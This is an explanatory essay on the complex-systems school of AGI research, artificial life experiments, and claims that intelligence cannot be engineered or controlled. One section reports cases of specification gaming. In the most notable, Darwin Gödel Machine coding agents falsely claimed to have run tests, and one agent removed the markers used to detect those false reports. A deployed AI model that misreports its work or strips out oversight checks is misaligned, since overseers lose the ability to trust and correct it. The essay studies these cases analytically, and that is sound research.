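# The complex-systems school of AGI and its arguments that intelligence cannot be engineered or controlled

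## Who were the complex-systems researchers in AGI, and what did they claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can learn and act across the range of tasks people can handle. Since the early 2000s, some researchers who hoped to build one have argued that a mind is a complex system, whose abilities arise from interactions among many parts and cannot be deduced from a description of those parts. Most concluded that builders would have to grow a mind or find one by experiment, because no one could engineer it from a specification. Some also doubted that anyone could guarantee such a mind's safety or hold it to the goals its designers gave it.

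"The complex-systems school" is a convenient label for researchers who never wrote a common manifesto, built very different things, and contradict one another on some points. Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, centred his argument about how AI research should proceed on complexity. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, leads the OpenCog software project, and Kristinn Thórisson designs programs that build most of their own structure from a small start. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, contribute to the argument from a similar premise about complexity, but they hardly belong to the school because they conclude that AGI is impossible.

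### The field and its forums

The term "AGI" spread from an edited volume. Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that he chose the phrase as the book's title after discussing it with contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997. In the volume's introduction, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel used "general" to distinguish AGI from "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. By then most AI researchers worked on narrow problems and expected the solutions to combine. Pennachin and Goertzel thought they would combine much less well than people believed, because the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation often differs from the best way to build it as part of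 a whole mind.

AGI researchers suspected that making broad, strongly generalising intelligence is a different kind of work from making narrow intelligence, an idea Goertzel later called the "core AGI hypothesis". That suspicion helps explain why arguments from complexity found an audience among them. If a mind were a collection of separate skills, engineers could build the skills one at a time, and interactions among them would matter little.

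Goertzel (2023) notes that any system with finite resources, including a person, will learn some things far better than others, so "general" has never meant unlimited. Beyond that, researchers use the word in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang's online guide to the field (2007, last updated February 2026), distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every computable problem, and systems that can at least try any problem they can represent. Wang, who has his own AGI design, NARS, also complains that many people now treat AGI as a synonym for large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, whereas most of the researchers discussed here meant something else.

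Wang reports that only about 40 researchers came to the first AGI workshop in 2006, and that they had no consensus on what AGI was or how to reach it. Mainstream AI researchers showed little interest, so the AGI researchers started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Much of the debate took place on two email lists, AGI and the older SL4, where the complexity camp often argued with people from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to work out how to make a superhuman AI safe before anyone built one. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, the institute's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky described general intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another. Both sides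 therefore saw minds as intricate and interdependent, but they disagreed about what a designer could do about it.

### Complex systems and emergence

A complex system has many interacting, adapting parts, and its overall behaviour shows regularities that are hard or impossible to derive from the rules of the parts. An ant colony is a common example. In many species, a foraging ant leaves a scent trail and tends to follow the trails of other ants. If two paths lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one get home sooner, so scent builds up faster there and draws more ants, which leave more scent. Before long most of the colony uses the shorter path, even though no ant has compared the two. Order that forms this way, through interactions among the parts and without a plan from outside, is called self-organisation.

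Emergence occurs when a whole system has a property that its parts lack. The colony's "choice" of path is emergent in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion as combining dependence on the parts with some autonomy from them. A tornado consists only of air, dust and debris, but one can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics.

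This definition of emergence is far too broad. It counts a circle's shape as emergent because the individual points have no shape, even though anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately deduce the circle. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls this "nominal" emergence and distinguishes it from two stricter kinds.

In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole follows entirely from the parts and their interactions, but one can derive it only by simulating every change in every part. Bedau contrasts this with the short-cut derivations of ordinary science. With a formula for a planet's orbit, one can calculate its position in a thousand years without calculating its position on each day in between, but no such formula exists for weakly emergent behaviour. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers of its own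 that nothing about the parts explains.

The philosopher David Chalmers draws the line a little differently in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). He calls a fact strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the lower-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the lower-level rules. One of his examples of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders form and travel across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but it follows from them and the starting position.

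The two accounts of weak emergence have different consequences for an engineer. Surprise wears off, because someone who has seen a hundred gliders expects the next one and can design with them. But familiarity doesn't help if there is no short-cut to predicting what the system will do. An argument that nobody can design a mind therefore needs something close to Bedau's version. The researchers did not always use such a strict definition. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe define emergent properties as ones that are "very hard to deduce" from the parts, without specifying how hard or for whom.

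Strong emergence is mostly irrelevant here. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science, and Chalmers accepts one clear case, consciousness. A computer program's code, data, inputs and any random numbers it draws determine what it does, so it will do the same thing again if all of these are the same. The claim that an artificial mind's behaviour is underivable can therefore mean at most that nobody can work it out without running the program or doing a computation about as long. People could still, in principle, run the program in a safe place first.

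### Where the school sits among AI designs

*A Survey of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, Metta and Sandini, 2007) offers one way to place these researchers. It divides the field into "cognitivist" and "emergent" systems. On the cognitivist view, thinking is computation on symbols, and in most such systems a programmer writes the descriptions of the world that the program then manipulates by rule. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated a strong version of this view in 1976, when they proposed that a physical system for manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Emergent systems include neural networks, models of the mind as a dynamical system, and "enactive" approaches, which treat cognition as part of how an autonomous system keeps itself going in its environment. All rely to some degree on self-organisation.

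Vernon and colleagues list twelve contrasts between cognitivist and emergent systems, a few of which bear directly on engineering and control. A cognitivist system's representations are usually its designer's own descriptions, so people can read them and add or extract knowledge. In an emergent system, a representation is a state of the whole network, which people cannot interpret directly. Cognitivist systems adapt by acquiring new knowledge, while emergent systems reorganise their own structure. An emergent system must also be autonomous, which is optional for a cognitivist one.

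The readable design's descriptions suit the conditions its programmers had in mind, and the further the system strays from those conditions, the more knowledge they must add by hand to keep it working. An emergent system might avoid this limit because its designers did not write its representations, but for the same reason they would struggle to inspect it.

Seven years later, Goertzel's survey of the AGI community, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), sorted designs into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist. Symbolic designs are the same as cognitivist ones. Emergentists expect abstract reasoning, and every other aspect of intelligence, to arise from the interaction of simple units. Hybrids combine the two approaches. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) also lists symbolic, emergent and hybrid as the recognised paradigms. Goertzel credits these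 three categories to a 2008 survey by Włodzisław Duch.

Goertzel added the universalist category. Universalist theorists start from a procedure that would be enormously intelligent with unlimited computing power, then try to scale it down. The best-known such procedure is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. It picks the actions with the highest expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to the simpler ones.

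The categories were still in use in 2021, when Bennett's *The Artificial Scientist* compared logicist, emergentist and universalist approaches and concluded that AGI needed some combination of them. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) instead sorts approaches by what they are meant to maximise, including "scale-maxing", the bet that more computing power, more data and larger models will produce intelligence.

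The complex-systems school fits poorly into the emergentist category. Its members share a view about where intelligence comes from, but they have tried to produce it in quite different ways. Goertzel classes his own OpenCog as a hybrid, since it runs symbolic, neural and evolutionary methods on one shared network of knowledge. Thórisson's system, AERA, reasons by explicit deduction over small causal models that it builds itself. Goertzel does count large language models as broadly emergentist, although their builders engineer the architecture with great care and the school had little to do with them. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had yet got abstract reasoning or complex language processing out of a purely emergentist system, but in 2023 he conceded that, because of these models, this was no longer true of language.

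### Three claims that people run together

Debates about complexity and AGI tend to slide between three claims:

- **Claim A:** nobody can design a mind from a specification; builders must grow one or find one by experiment.
- **Claim B:** nobody can build a mind at all.
- **Claim C:** nobody can guarantee that a mind, once built, will be safe, or keep it under control.

"Control" here means the ability of designers or operators to keep a system's behaviour within limits they have chosen.

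None of the claims follows from another without further premises. For example, "nobody can design it" does not imply "nobody can control it". Brewers discovered fermentation by trial and kept it within useful limits for centuries before anyone knew what yeast was, by adjusting temperature and ingredients and throwing away bad batches. Anyone who argues that minds can't be controlled in the same way must also show that control depends on deriving behaviour in advance, so that testing, confinement and correction would not be enough. The reverse inference also fails, because a team could write every line of a program to an exact specification and still lose control of it if the specification contained the wrong goal. This is roughly what worried the Singularity Institute.

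Claim B is in tension with claim A, though people often cite the same facts about complexity for both. If nobody can build a mind, then nobody can design one, but growing one, the approach recommended under A, will fail too. Getting from A to B requires showing that no search or process of growth inside a computer could arrive at what evolution arrived at. If B is true, there will also be no artificial minds for C to apply to, though C might still apply to narrower machines. C doesn't support B, because a mind could be possible to build even if it were impossible to control.

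Claim C also varies widely in strength. A weak version is that engineers cannot give an absolute guarantee of how a mind will behave, just as they cannot give one for a bridge. The strong version, that operators could not keep a mind within any limits they chose, is far more alarming and needs a much stronger argument.

| | A: no design from a specification | B: no building at all | C: no guarantee, no control |
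|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes | No | Only that absolute guarantees are out of reach |
| Thórisson | Yes | No | No |
| Goertzel | Yes, loosely | No | A form of it: goals change as the mind develops |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No: growing a mind would fail too | Yes | Does not arise |

Thórisson's row shows that a person can hold A without C. In the AERA project's own description, which Wang reproduces, the system starts from a "seed" of code and improves itself after it leaves the laboratory, "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". This describes the project's goal and is weak evidence that the boundaries would hold.

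Goertzel is harder to classify. He plainly rejects B. The introduction he wrote with Pennachin contrasts AGI with perpetual motion, which physics forbids, and calls AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one. That description fits poorly with A, as does the title of a two-volume work he co-wrote in 2014, *Engineering General Intelligence*. He most likely thinks that people can engineer the architecture and the conditions for growth, but that the intelligence itself has to emerge from the parts' interactions.

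Goertzel's form of C concerns goals. Goertzel and Monroe describe humans as self-organising, complex adaptive systems. They draw on David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", which holds that intelligence is centrally about changing oneself to see the world in new ways, including by forming new goals. In his 2023 paper, Goertzel contrasts this with the usual design of learning agents, in which the reward is separate from the agent pursuing it. On the open-ended view, goals organise themselves and change along with the rest of the mind. If he is right, the goals a designer installs are only a starting point, but he would need a further argument to show that the designer could not influence how they change.

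## Why did artificial life suggest that minds must be grown?

The doubt behind claim A, that nobody can write a mind's specification, is about as old as the electronic computer. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann discussed a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons, simple units that fire when enough of their inputs fire. They had shown that a finite network of these units can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The limits of such networks then depend on what people can describe.

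Von Neumann doubted that people could describe everything a brain does. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the description gets longer as it covers triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps, and triangles that consist only of shading. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing resembles another, and nobody knows how long a description of that ability would be. Von Neumann suggested that the simplest description of something this complicated might be the thing itself. The wiring of the visual brain might be simpler than any account, in words or in logic, of what the wiring does.

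If he was right, an engineer gains nothing by writing the specification first, because it would be at least as complicated as the finished machine. But he offered this as a possibility and didn't prove it. He still thought people needed a new logical theory to understand such machines.

Alan Turing (1950) had a more practical reason for wanting to grow a mind. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in conversation, and he estimated that at his own rate of work about sixty people would need fifty years to write it. To save time, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. If the child program learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness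 can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is close to claim A. But he thought the teacher might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, so he did not accept the strong version of claim C.

### Langton's programme

Von Neumann also worked out how a machine could reproduce. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and evolution has often made them more complex, even though it seems natural to assume that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. His design combines a constructor, which builds any machine from a description, with a copier, which duplicates descriptions. A controller runs both and puts the duplicate description inside the new machine. If the description covers all three parts, the whole machine reproduces.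 Christopher Langton points out in *Artificial Life* that the design uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, and that biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

Langton, a computer scientist, named the field of artificial life, which studies lifelike processes, such as evolution and development, in software, machines or chemistry. He organised its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987, which drew 160 people. He reported afterwards that the most lifelike demonstrations all worked from the bottom up, with many simple parts following local rules and no rule for the whole. Craig Reynolds showed simulated birds called "boids", each of which steered clear of obstacles, avoided bumping into its neighbours and stayed near them. Together they moved as a flock. Reynolds had not scripted the flocking or what happened in one run, when the flock split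 to pass a pillar and a bird that hit the pillar fluttered for a moment, then struggled along behind the others.

Langton thought top-down design failed because a designer who writes rules for the whole must anticipate the results of all the interactions among the parts, which he called "probably impossible in the general case". In *Artificial Life*, he says there is no general way to derive a machine's behaviour from a specification of its structure, or its structure from a specification of its behaviour. The only way to find out what some machines do is to run them. Someone who wants a particular behaviour but can't explain how to produce it may have to find a suitable machine by trial and error.

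This argument depends heavily on the words "in general". No method works for every possible machine, but engineers mostly build machines whose behaviour they can work out. To reach claim A, one must also show that no mind is a machine of that kind. Langton had some evidence that living things are not, because they consist of many parts acting at once without a central controller, but he had less evidence about minds. By his own account, biologists already knew many of the mechanisms of life, while nobody knew the mechanisms of intelligence.

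### Tierra

The best-known experiment in artificial life is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory usually holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy, which starts running as a separate program. All the programs take turns using the processor.

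Ray made the copying imperfect. On average Tierra flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate. When memory is about 80 per cent full, Ray's "reaper" routine starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make many errors are deleted sooner. Programs that reproduce faster or survive longer therefore leave more descendants. In most earlier simulations of evolution, the programmer wrote a "fitness function", a formula that scores each candidate to determine which ones reproduce. Ray didn't write one, because the programs did their own reproducing.

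Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, and Ray showed how a single flipped bit can produce one. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the program calculates its length only up to the start of its copying routine, which is 45 instructions. It copies only those instructions, so its offspring have no copying routine.

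In Tierra, a 45-instruction program can't reproduce alone because it lacks a copying routine. But programs can read and run each other's code, though they can't write in each other's memory, so the short program can live as a parasite by finding and running a neighbour's copying routine. In runs that favour small programs, it outcompetes its hosts because it has less to copy. As hosts become scarce, fewer parasites have one within reach, and the reaper removes those whose calls fail. The hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

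Then 79-instruction programs appeared that resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite got around the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine took over the parasite's processor time and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had wiped out the parasites, 61-instruction programs appeared that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and then 27-instruction cheaters that exploited them. Ray hadn't planned any of these relationships.

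Ray did a good deal of engineering before he concluded that it seemed "rather easy to create life". Almost any mutation breaks an ordinary machine-code program, so he designed a language of only 32 instructions in which programs find code by matching patterns, somewhat as molecules do. He chose a simulated computer partly for safety. He couldn't foresee what would evolve, and self-copying programs that evolved directly on real machines might be hard to eradicate. In Tierra they were just data, so he could limit where they ran.

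He also quoted a warning from Peter Cariani, who studied emergence in devices. Cariani thought that devices able to evolve their own criteria of success would be useless for people's purposes, because those criteria might well diverge from people's own. This is an early version of the worry about goals in claim C.

Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major groups of animals appeared, but Tierra didn't do so. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Russell Standish measured how much of each program's code affected its behaviour towards other programs. If many different versions of the code would behave identically, the program contains little information for its length. Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity showed no sign of increasing. Standish estimated that the ancestor contained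 about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a 397-instruction program from late in the run contained about 34.

He tried again in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, varying how strongly the system penalised long programs. In the best run, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first fifty million steps. But only simple programs appeared after about four billion steps, although the run continued to ten billion.

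Standish reports the common explanation that evolving programs soon exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Chris Adami's group did increase complexity in Avida, a similar system, by giving programs extra processor time when they completed arithmetic tasks. This meant that the researchers decided what counted as success, which Ray had wanted to leave to evolution. Alastair Channon describes a statistical test for unbounded evolution that only the fossil record had passed before his own system did. Even so, *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still lists open-ended evolution as an area where the limits of artificial life are evident.

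Tierra is good evidence that simple copying and selection can produce things nobody designed, but weak evidence that the same process would produce a mind. A mind would need complexity to keep growing for a very long time, and in Tierra that growth stopped early.

### From organisms to minds

Several people nevertheless applied the approach to intelligence. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, described robots he had built without a central model of the world. One of them, Allen, had a layer of control that kept it away from obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action fairly directly and kept working when Brooks added the next. He argued that an observer might see a purpose in such a robot's behaviour even though no part of the robot represented that purpose.

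Brooks's robots support the case for decentralised control, but they don't show that intelligence must be grown, because he designed the layers by hand and debugged each one in the real world before adding another. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, his 1989 paper with Anita Flynn, proposed exploring planets with many small robots, which would be "out of control" only in the sense that they needed no operator on the ground.

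Daniel Hillis, who designed a computer with thousands of processors working at once, came closer to claim A. In his 1988 essay *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, he called emergence seductive because it might let people build intelligence without first understanding it, but complained that the idea alone gives a builder no guidance. By *Close to the Singularity* (1995), he had a method, which was to evolve intelligent programs. He still thought that people could in principle engineer a mind piece by piece, but guessed that it would take three hundred years. Engineers handle complexity by dividing a machine into parts with agreed connections between them, and he doubted that the brain divides so neatly.

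Hillis had already evolved programs that sort items into order. He began with random sequences of instructions, kept the 10 per cent that sorted best, and produced a new generation by exchanging pieces of code between them and adding mutations. After many generations, he had programs that he couldn't explain but that he said were much more efficient than any he could have written by hand.

Evolution did not always improve much on human designs, and sometimes it did worse. In 1990 Hillis published an experiment on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons. His best evolved network for 16 items used 61 comparisons, one more than a network that a person had designed in 1969.

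Hillis trusted his sorting programs because he had tested them. He also asked whether anyone should let an evolved program fly an aeroplane. He answered that a human pilot is also a product of evolution, and that he trusted the pilot more than the carefully engineered plane. But passengers have good reason to trust pilots, because people have watched similar pilots fly for many years and airlines train and examine each one. A newly evolved program has no such record, and it may fail in ways that no human pilot would.

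Kevin Kelly, a journalist who attended the Los Alamos workshop, brought these ideas to a wide audience. The main theme of his book *Out of Control* (1994) is that as machines and institutions become more complex, people will have to make them more biological to manage them. He expected artificial evolution to become the most powerful force in technology. One section of the book is titled "Learning to surrender our creations", and Kelly listed as disadvantages of swarms that they are hard to control, predict and understand. But he thought people could still steer a swarm roughly, as a shepherd steers a flock. He described giving up precise control to gain adaptability, and did not prove that control must disappear.

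In the 1990s, Hugo de Garis used special hardware in Kyoto to evolve small neural circuits, and he planned to join tens of thousands of them into an artificial brain for a robot kitten. He selected circuits for what they did, so he didn't need to know how they worked. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he inferred that anyone who built vastly more intelligent machines this way could not predict how the machines would treat people, so nobody could rule out that they would decide to exterminate humanity.

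De Garis goes from claim A to claim C without showing that testing, confinement and correction would fail. Someone who selects a circuit for its behaviour learns something about how it behaves under test conditions, but has no assurance about how it will behave under others. This is a serious gap if the machine is powerful, but it doesn't make hostility likely.

The historian George Dyson turned the general idea into a law in his essay *The Third Law* (2019), which lists three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, concerns how complex a controller must be. The second, which Dyson attributes to von Neumann, is that the simplest description of a complex system's behaviour is the system itself, though von Neumann said only that this might be true. The third, Dyson's own, is that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated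 to understand.

The third law is a conjecture. People don't fully understand brains, but they may someday, and other intelligent systems may be easier to understand. Dyson himself pointed out that people can build something without understanding it, so their ignorance wouldn't necessarily keep intelligent machines from arriving. The law therefore doesn't support claim B. If the law is true, claim A is more plausible, and people would have machines they can't explain.

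### Does evolution lead to the edge of chaos?

Hillis had complained that emergence gives builders no guidance, but one idea from artificial life seemed to offer some. He introduced Langton's *A Dynamical Pattern* (1996) by crediting Langton with the idea that life exists at the transition between order and disorder, "right at the edge of chaos". If evolution also drove systems towards this edge whenever they had to compute something difficult, builders could look there for systems capable of such computation.

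Langton had studied the idea in cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life in which every cell follows the same rule for responding to its neighbours. For cells that are either on or off, his measure lambda is the fraction of entries in the rule's table that turn a cell on. Activity usually dies out when lambda is near zero and is usually chaotic when lambda is near one half. In between, some rules produce structures that last, move and interact. In 1988 Norman Packard reported that rules he evolved to perform a computation gathered near the values of lambda where order gives way to chaos.

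Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993) and got a very different result. They evolved rules for the same task as Packard, in which a row of cells must turn entirely on if most of its cells started on, and entirely off if most started off. This is hard because each cell responds only to its own state and those of the three neighbours on either side, so no cell has information about the whole row. The evolved rules had values clustered much closer to one half than to Packard's critical values.

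Mitchell and colleagues also explained why to expect this result. The task treats "on" and "off" symmetrically, so a rule that does it well should turn cells on about as often as it turns them off, which puts lambda near one half. They concluded that Packard had probably misinterpreted his results. Their experiment removes the main experimental evidence that evolution moves toward the edge of chaos, and with it a recipe for growing intelligence. It doesn't refute every version of the edge-of-chaos idea, because it covers only one task and one rough measure.

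### When evolution satisfies the wrong measure

If builders can't specify a mind, they might specify a test for one and use evolution to produce something that passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects accounts from researchers who had tried this on much smaller problems. Many had evolved something that met their measure of success but defeated its purpose.

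One example is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Its developers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order. Hillis had relied on the same kind of test to show that his evolved sorting programs worked, but such tests are reliable only if their author has anticipated what could go wrong.

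The other case took longer to resolve. Charles Ofria was using Avida to study how digital organisms cope with high rates of mutation, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The main population's reproduction rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

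Ofria found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. Reproduction speeds still rose, because some organisms now randomly performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction on some occasions and not on others. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction speeds along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that suddenly reproduced faster than its ancestors.

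The organisms were not aware of the test. Ofria's rule deleted fast reproducers that showed their speed in the test, so the fast reproducers that remained were those that didn't. The same thing could happen to anyone who repeatedly selects systems using a test that differs from the conditions of use, whether or not the systems are intelligent. Researchers contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such failures happen. It does show that people who grow a system still have to specify what counts as success. Ofria's eventual fix is also evidence against the strong version of claim C, because he regained control by monitoring the population where it lived, without predicting what would evolve.

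### Recent descendants

Ray had skipped the origin of life by writing the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) asked whether such programs could arise without anyone writing them. Their main simulation, listed as "bff" in Antikythera's *Glossary*, starts with about 130,000 strings of 64 random bytes. A few byte values work as instructions, including some that copy bytes, and the rest do nothing. The simulation has no fitness function. It repeatedly joins two randomly chosen strings, runs the result as a program that can overwrite itself, and separates the halves.

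For a long time little seems to happen. Then, in many runs, a string appears that copies itself over whatever string it meets, and its descendants quickly take over. This happened within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of runs. It could also happen with random mutation switched off, so interactions alone could produce copiers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found the same effect with several other programming languages. In one very simple language, however, self-copying programs were possible but never arose, so the human choice of language still mattered a great deal. The experiment strengthens the case that replication can emerge from very little, but it shows almost nothing about how to get from replication to intelligence.

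The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies evolution to programs that are already fairly capable. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for most real programs, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. They began with a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run code. The agent examined records of its failures and proposed a change to its own software, and the researchers' system tested the modified agent on programming problems. The system kept working versions in an archive and chose the parents of later versions from it. It sometimes chose weaker ones, because a poor version can lead to a good one several steps later.

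After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, and its score on another benchmark, Polyglot, from about 14 to 31 per cent. Versions without the archive or without self-modification improved less. The language model stayed fixed, and only the software around it evolved. The experiment therefore shows that trial and error can improve a system whose most capable part came from elsewhere, but not that it can grow a mind out of simple parts.

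Zhang and colleagues also encountered Ofria's problem. Their agents sometimes wrote that they had run tests when they hadn't, so the researchers set up a run that rewarded agents for doing so less often. To detect false reports, they had the software add markers to its records whenever an agent used a tool. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers the detection relied on, without solving the problem of false reports. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change in the agent's ancestry and could read the altered code.

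## Why might knowing the parts not tell you what the whole will do?

Artificial life showed that people can grow things they didn't design, but not that they have to. Writing a mind might still be easier than growing one. Loosemore first argued explicitly against this in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (2005), a message to the SL4 list. He repeated the argument with extra hedges in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), turned it into a paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), and defended it in a long reply to a blogger in 2008.

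### Loosemore's argument

Put together from these writings, the argument goes:

1. Systems whose units interact in tangled, nonlinear ways tend to show overall regularities that nobody can derive from the rules of the units.
2. Every workable design for a mind has units of this kind, above all once it includes learning and development.
3. So there is probably no analytic route from a mind's mechanisms to its overall behaviour.
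4. So designers can't read off the right mechanisms from the behaviour they want.
5. They should instead build many complete systems with different mechanisms and compare how they behave.

Interactions are nonlinear when effects aren't proportional to causes, so adding up the separate effects of two changes doesn't reliably predict their combined effect. Loosemore used "tangled" to mean that the units depend on one another in ways that no mathematician could express in solvable equations. He called the missing route in the third step a "global-local disconnect".

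Loosemore presented the first premise as an observation about the systems that people call complex, not as something he had proved, and he admitted that no fixed set of features always produces the effect. But on his blog in 2008, he suggested four warning signs: mechanisms that remember their past, change over time, treat individuals differently, and respond nonlinearly. He told readers they would not find a system with all four that anyone understood.

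A member of the AGI email list answered that many AI systems had all four features and had worked much as planned, though he couldn't name one offhand. Loosemore replied that he had never said narrow systems couldn't work. He predicted that nobody could extend them into AGI, because the effects of complexity would take over once a system ran on its own for a lifetime. His critic then pointed to Google's search service, which he said arguably had all four features and had stayed remarkably stable for about a decade. Loosemore's reply about narrow systems weakens his case, because if some tangled systems do roughly what their designers intended, he needs a way to tell how much tangling is too much, and he didn't offer one.

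The second premise is more plausible. A mind has to form new concepts from experience and connect them to things in the world, which AI researchers call grounding. Loosemore thought programmers had avoided this problem by writing the concepts into their programs themselves. Goertzel agreed that any AGI would contain a lot of complexity, but he did not accept Loosemore's conclusion.

On SL4, Loosemore mainly criticized the Singularity Institute's enthusiasm for Bayesian reasoning, which revises the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. He allowed that Bayesian mathematics might approximately describe how a mind behaves, but objected to assuming that the small mechanisms inside it are Bayesian too. Ptolemy's followers could match any planet's path by adding more epicycles, or circles moving on circles, but they were still wrong about what made planets move. Loosemore wrote the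 next day that a complex system would be "an utter freak" if its parts behaved like the whole.

Yudkowsky hadn't quite made that assumption. He said he used Bayesian mathematics to measure how well a mind performs, much as an aircraft designer measures lift, and that knowing how to measure success isn't enough to achieve it. But others came closer to the view Loosemore attacked. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is Complex Emergence Necessary for AGI?*, wrote that an AI whose safety people could verify would have to be "Bayesian from the ground up". He expected rational components in a rational framework to add up to a rational whole. Some properties do carry over from parts to wholes, as when a long proof is valid because every step is valid. Loosemore wanted someone to demonstrate that rationality carries over too, in a working system that learned its own concepts, and nobody on the list had one.

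He also argued that if working minds are complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee a "Friendly AI", the institute's term for one that reliably acts for people's good. In a passage that Wilson quoted, he compared demanding proof of friendliness to asking someone to prove that no tree could ever evolve a red smiley face on every leaf. He thought there might be weaker indications that an AI was friendly, and he emphatically denied that he was saying nobody could build an AGI.

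### A glider worked out by hand

Loosemore's favourite example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Every square on a grid is a cell, either live or dead, with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three stays alive, and any other live cell dies (Zwirn, *Explaining Emergence*, 2023).

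Here are four steps of a glider, with live cells marked #:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In the first step, the live cell at the top and the one at the left end of the row of three each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive: the one above the left end of the row and the one below its middle. After three more steps, the original shape is back, one square further down and one further right.

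Anyone who has done this once can stop simulating. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so every four steps after that must move the glider by the same amount. On an otherwise empty grid, it will be 1,000 squares down and 1,000 squares right after 4,000 steps.

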